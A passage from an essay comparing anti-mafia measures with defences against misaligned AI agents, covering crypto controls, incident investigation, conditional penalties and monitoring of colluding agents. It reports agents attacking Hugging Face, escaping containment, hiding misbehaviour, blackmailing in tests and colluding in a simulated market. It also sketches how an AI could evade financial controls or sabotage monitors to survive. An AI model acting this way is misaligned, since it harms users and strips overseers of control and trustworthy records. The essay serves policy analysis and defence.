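Cryptocurrency is harder to control. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that many independent computers keep the record of payments, so no bank can freeze an account or cancel a transfer. Anyone can see the payments, but the accounts are identified by codes rather than names. Agents already use cryptocurrency. Several companies offer tools that give an agent its own wallet, and a payment standard called x402 lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value.

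Smart contracts, which are programs stored on such a network, are a further problem because they can hold money and pay it out automatically, and usually nobody can change them, including their creator. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that is told to increase its holdings and launches a pyramid scheme. Switching off the agent would not stop the scheme from taking money from new victims. Smart contracts could also help criminal partners who don't trust each other, because the program pays whoever delivers the agreed goods or service. The Cosa Nostra's courts did some of this work for its members.

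Exchanges that trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money often have to identify their customers, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze or confiscate funds. An agent can try to get around these controls by looking for exchanges with weak checks or using services that mix many people's payments to hide where they came from. Criminals do the same, and stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite the issuers' powers.

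AI agents still handle money carelessly. One called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, lost $100,000 when an attacker inserted a command. Money that a court can't recover from an agent may therefore be fairly easy to steal, which limits how much current agents could accumulate.

Identity checks may work better on rentals of computing power than on payments. An agent can receive cryptocurrency without a bank, but it has to run on somebody's computers. If companies that rent out large amounts of computing power had to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, they could refuse a buyer that nobody would vouch for. An AI could hire a person to sign the contract or find a seller that didn't check. But a hired buyer can go to the police, and most small sellers couldn't supply the data centre that the most capable models need.

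Existing controls on money also apply to AI agents that use banks, but they need changes to work on agents that hold cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels suggest testing agents before release for their ability to use cryptocurrency networks, building off switches into the smart contracts that agents create, and adapting fraud detection to spot agents' payments.

These controls can conflict with leniency. A misaligned AI considering informing wants a payment that nobody can take back, while police want to be able to seize whatever an AI holds. A smart contract could satisfy the informer by locking up the reward in advance and releasing it once an independent examiner confirmed the evidence. The examiner would still have to be honest, and the AI would have to believe that the contract was real.

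## Defences that protect institutions and victims

A gang that has lost its leaders and money can still have allies on the town council, and its victims may still be too frightened to stop paying. Governments and citizens have therefore tried replacing captured officials, having outsiders investigate them, refusing payment together, and offering residents better protection than the gang does.

### Dissolving infiltrated councils

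Italy's national government gained the power to dismiss town councils infiltrated by the mafia in 1991. The prefect, who represents the national government in a province, sends a team to examine a suspect council's contracts and files. If the team finds strong signs of infiltration, the cabinet can remove the mayor and all the councillors. Three commissioners then run the town, usually for 12 to 18 months. The government doesn't need a criminal conviction, so the mafia has less time to find new allies than it would if prosecutors charged councillors one at a time. Italian governments have used the power more than 300 times.

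Dissolving a council hurts the local economy in the short term. In *Mafia and Public Spending*, Acconcia, Corsetti and Simonelli (2014) found that the commissioners sharply cut spending on public works, and estimated that each euro cut reduced the province's output by about €1.50. The longer-term effects look better. In *Organized Crime and Economic Growth*, Fenizia and Saggio (2024) compared towns whose councils the government dissolved with similar towns elsewhere. Employment and the number of firms rose after dissolution, mostly in industries where the mafia had been strong. The gains were also concentrated in towns where fewer of the old politicians won re-election.

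Dissolving a town's council works only if the national government is cleaner than the town and honest people are willing to stand for office afterwards. The national government dissolved the council of Lamezia Terme, a city in Calabria, in 1991, 2002 and 2017.

### Withdrawing a compromised AI system

An institution that relies on AI could copy this method by withdrawing a system when there is good evidence that someone has compromised it, without waiting for proof of a crime. It would also have to check everything that depends on the system, such as the records it wrote, the agents it instructed and any later models it helped to train. In Cahyono's experiment, new agents often picked up the habits of an experienced colluder when rewards continued, much as re-elected politicians can bring back the old arrangements.

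A US bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that the proposal came days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped containment during a security test.

The legal power to remove an AI system is of little use if the institution can't work without it. Suppose a ministry moves its 200 inspectors to other jobs when it installs an AI, and each year 10% of those remaining leave the ministry. About 118 remain after five years and 70 after ten, and most of them are out of practice. A minister who discovers a problem in the tenth year may keep a suspect system rather than stop awarding contracts.

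Some evidence from medicine suggests that skills can fade much faster. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop appeared within months, though the study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused it.

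An institution can preserve its staff's skills by having them do some of the work without AI. In a ministry that uses AI to assess tenders, for example, inspectors could decide a randomly chosen tenth themselves. They would stay in practice, and the ministry could compare their decisions with the AI's. A second AI system would be a weaker backup than the inspectors if it shared the first one's flaws. Ceasing to use a captured AI is therefore a good defence only for institutions that keep paying staff they seem not to need.

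### Investigators whom suspects can't refuse

Someone first has to discover that an institution is compromised, and its own staff may be the last to report it. In June 1973 Peter Godber, a senior police officer in Hong Kong, fled to Britain while the police force's own anti-corruption office was investigating how he had acquired more than HK$4 million. After public protests, the governor set up the Independent Commission Against Corruption in February 1974, which was separate from the police and reported directly to him. Its investigators could search premises and examine bank accounts, and an official who lived far beyond his salary had to explain how or face prosecution.

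Godber went to prison in 1975. In 1977 police officers angry about the investigations stormed the commission's offices, and the governor granted a partial amnesty for older offences. Widespread, organized bribery in the police largely disappeared in the following years. The commission usually gets much of the credit, but one city's history isn't enough to tell how much it deserves.

Such bodies also need a government that keeps supporting them. Guatemala's UN-backed commission against impunity investigated President Jimmy Morales's campaign finances. He refused to renew its mandate, and it closed in 2019. Albania's special prosecutors, who are investigating the agency behind the country's AI minister, have a further protection against bribery, because they and their close relatives must agree to checks on their finances and communications.

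### Investigating AI incidents

Companies currently investigate most AI incidents themselves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, which had contacted the FBI by then. The attack involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. In May 2026, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several major developers acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by trying to hide what they had done.

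On 28 July 2026, METR said outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. More thorough studies would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Investigators would ask whether the agents had deceived people, whether copies had colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

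This much access is useful because an action alone doesn't reveal why a model took it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model may do something harmful for benign reasons, such as a misunderstanding. In that case a simple filter might prevent a repeat, but a model that broke the rule on purpose would find a way around it.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack got some of this access. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and Redwood Research notes that they took no payment. But the inquiry was narrow. According to the report's opening, reposted by beSpacific (2026), it focused on one week in July and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's internal investigation.

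Two experts quoted by Common Dreams object that the investigators had access only "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, because no American agency has both authority and expertise. Before 1974, Hong Kong's police force investigated itself, which created much the same problem.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress that would give the government more power. None had become law by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would instead rely on independent organizations to test models. MONITOR would also require approval before a company released an advanced model, while FRONTIER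 would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would also require companies to report incidents, and would allow civil penalties and emergency orders to stop a model, according to a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act required incident reports too, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a duty to report is weaker than an investigator's right to enter, because the company still decides what to look for. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also start only after 18 months.

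Outside investigation may work even better on AI than on people. If the developer has kept the model, investigators can put it back in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail each time, which no detective can do with a suspect. The model might behave better if it recognized the test, so investigators would also need reliable records of the original incident. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record what agents do as critical security infrastructure. That month it reported that two researchers had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of testing.

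### Refusing together

Investigators often depend on victims who are willing to talk. In January 1991 Libero Grassi, who owned a clothing factory in Palermo, published an open letter telling the mafia that he would not pay protection money. Few other business owners supported him, and the mafia murdered him that August.

In 2004 a group of young people covered central Palermo with stickers saying that a people who pay the *pizzo* have no dignity. Their movement, Addiopizzo ("goodbye, *pizzo*"), first got thousands of consumers to sign a pledge to buy from businesses that refused to pay. In 2006 it published a list of about 100 such businesses, which grew to several hundred over the next decade. In *Values Against Violence*, Vaccaro and Palazzo (2015) argue that the activists succeeded by linking refusal to values that people in Palermo already held. Owners who joined could see that they had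 customers and allies, which Grassi had lacked.

Publicity also makes punishing refusal more expensive for a gang. Suppose burning an ordinary shop costs a gang the equivalent of $5,000 and keeps other shops paying $20,000. If burning a shop on the public list leads to an investigation that costs the gang $50,000, the gang is better off leaving that shop alone. Arson destroyed the warehouse of one Addiopizzo member in 2007, but public support helped him reopen. Italy also has a fund that compensates businesses for damage they suffer after refusing extortion.

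It is hard to tell how much the movement reduced extortion. Police captured two of the mafia's most important bosses in 2006 and 2007, which may itself have made it safer to refuse to pay. The businesses that joined may also have been those the mafia was least likely to attack.

Laws that ban ransom payments are meant to make all victims refuse to pay. In 1991 Italy began freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families so that they couldn't pay. North Carolina and Florida have banned public bodies from paying criminals who lock their computer systems. If an attack costs a criminal $10,000 and has a 30% chance of bringing in $100,000, it earns $20,000 on average. If a ban reduces the chance of payment to 5%, the criminal loses $5,000 per attack on average and has no financial reason to attack.

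A ban on ransom payments protects future victims but harms present ones. A hospital that would lose $1 million without its files is $900,000 worse off if it can't pay a $100,000 ransom. It may pay secretly, and police then learn less about the attackers. A ban that covers only some organisations can also shift attacks to the rest. A government that bans payment should therefore help victims restore their systems and bear part of their losses.

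Companies could similarly announce that they will suspend any AI agent that makes a threat, and that employees who report blackmail will not lose their jobs over the secret involved. The executive in Anthropic's blackmail tests would then have had less reason to give in, though he might still have feared for his marriage.

Refusal will not be safe against an AI that can punish everyone who refuses, as in the example of the hundred shops. An AI can publish a thousand secrets about as easily as one. It could also disguise an attack as a software fault, and then the publicity that protects Addiopizzo's members would not help. Public refusal therefore works best when victims have good backups, can identify the attacker and share the cost of damage.

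### When the state offers what gangs offer

A baker who can call the police and settle disputes in court has less reason to pay a gang, which suggests that governments could weaken gangs by supplying the same services. Medellín's city government tested this idea with Blattman, Lessing and colleagues, who describe the results in *Gang Rule* and in *State-building on the Margin* (2022). They identified 80 neighbourhoods where the state was weak and armed groups competed with it. In half of them, the city increased its non-police street presence about tenfold for two years, with staff who helped residents obtain services and resolve disputes.

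The gangs did not govern any less. Residents' opinions of the state improved where it had been relatively strong at the start. Where the state had been weakest, the city often failed to deliver what its staff had promised. The experiment therefore fairly tests what a real government managed to do, but it can't show what a much better service might have achieved.

A second comparison suggests that better services might not have been enough. When Medellín redrew its internal boundaries in 1987, some blocks ended up with better access to the state than similar blocks nearby. Over the following decades, gangs governed those blocks more. This fits what gang leaders said about keeping neighbourhoods orderly so that police would stay away from their drug business.

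A government could reduce demand for an AI's protection by giving hospitals, schools and small firms free security software, backups and help after attacks. If this cut a school's expected monthly loss from $300 to $100, an AI could no longer charge it $250 a month for protection. But an AI that wanted goodwill more than money could offer its help for free, as Medellín's gangs did. Public protection would still be worthwhile because it reduces the damage from attacks, but it would not reliably remove a parasitic AI whose income came from something else.

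### Making violence the costliest choice

How governments punish gangs can also change how the gangs behave. In *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017), Lessing compared crackdowns on drug traffickers in Colombia, Mexico and Brazil. He found that traffickers fought the state less when it reserved its harshest measures for those who used violence than when it attacked all of them regardless of how they behaved.

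Suppose fighting the police is worth 20 to a cartel. If the government imposes a penalty of 50 whether or not the cartel fights, fighting leaves it 20 better off than staying peaceful. If the penalty is 10 for a peaceful cartel and 50 for a violent one, fighting adds 40 to its penalty and leaves it 20 worse off. The second policy uses less force and gives the cartel a better reason to stay peaceful.

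From 2008, police in Rio de Janeiro announced in advance which slums they would occupy, and gave priority to reducing armed violence over ending drug sales. Gun battles between police and traffickers became much rarer for several years, until the programme deteriorated. Three countries are a small sample, and other things changed in each, but the reasoning explains a pattern that a simple theory of deterrence would not predict.

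An AI company that deletes any model showing signs of misalignment repeats the mistake of the uniform crackdown. A model that cares about survival would lose no more by sabotaging its monitors than by admitting to a minor violation. The company could instead respond mildly to small or confessed violations and severely to threats, sabotage and tampering with records. This requires monitoring that distinguishes these acts and a model that cares about the difference in treatment.

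Conditional punishment has a serious drawback: it rewards parasites for being quiet, and a quiet parasite can still grow. Rio's traffickers kept selling drugs, and an AI that never threatened anyone could keep diverting money and gaining influence. Penalties for such acts can be mild, but they must still outweigh what the AI gains.

### Public rules for groups of agents

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing groups of AI agents with public rules and automatic penalties. They argue that training and written instructions may not hold when breaking a rule helps an agent reach its goal, so they would change what the agent gains. A public document lists each rule and its penalty, a monitoring program looks for violations, and another program warns, fines or suspends offenders. Good behaviour can restore an agent's normal standing.

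The basic mathematics is simple. If breaking a rule gains an agent at most $200, a penalty above $200 makes it unprofitable, provided that the monitor catches every violation. A companion paper, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues' *Institutional AI* (2026), allows for missed violations by requiring

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*

Here *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* is its size and *G* is the gain from colluding. If the monitor catches half of all violations, the penalty has to be at least $400.

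Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the system in a simulated market, where two AI agents each decided how much of two products to make. The agents could collude by dividing the market, so that each dominated one product. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs, and ran 90 games under each set of rules.

| Rules | Games with severe collusion | Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 |
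|---|---|---|
| No rules against collusion | 50% | 3.10 |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more when it was in place. Monitoring and penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. The threat of punishment was rarely enough alone, since 81 of the 90 games involved at least one warning or penalty. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended agents only 12 times. Fines started at 35% of an agent's profit for the round and could rise to 100%.

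These results are promising, but the monitor looked for some of the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so the agents may have learned to avoid those patterns rather than to compete. The penalties also came with regular notices about each agent's standing and how to recover it, which may explain part of the improvement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds, and say they still need to test larger groups and agents that can talk to each other.

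The agents in the experiment also wanted profit and could not leave the market, so fines always mattered to them. An AI running on stolen computers would not have agreed to the rules, and nobody could fine it. *Institutional AI* is therefore better suited to preventing capture among agents that firms already control than to stopping an agent that has escaped. Whoever runs the monitor would also be an attractive target for bribes, though a public rulebook and permanent records would make tampering easier to notice.

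### Seven defences compared

The table covers the four main defences above and the three that target a group's members and money.

| Defence | Evidence from organized crime | What it needs to work on AI | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency for informers | Mafia murders fell after Italy's 1991 law, but a crackdown may also have helped | A reward the AI wants and an offer it believes | Needs major changes |
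| Charging the whole organization | Mass convictions in Palermo and New York | A person or company that is legally responsible | Fails against agents alone |
| Following the money | Large confiscations, but their effect on crime is unclear | Payments through someone who obeys courts | Works with banks, less well with cryptocurrency |
| Replacing infiltrated bodies | Employment rose after Italy dissolved councils | People who can do the work without the AI | Works if institutions keep those skills |
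| Independent investigators | Organized police bribery largely ended in Hong Kong | Legal access to models, staff and reliable records | The most promising of the seven |
| Collective refusal | Hundreds of businesses joined Addiopizzo, but its effect on extortion is unclear | Limited damage, shared losses and an identifiable attacker | Works against takers that can't punish everyone |
| Removing demand for protection | More city services did not reduce gang rule in Medellín | A taker that depends on selling protection | Reduces harm but is weak alone |
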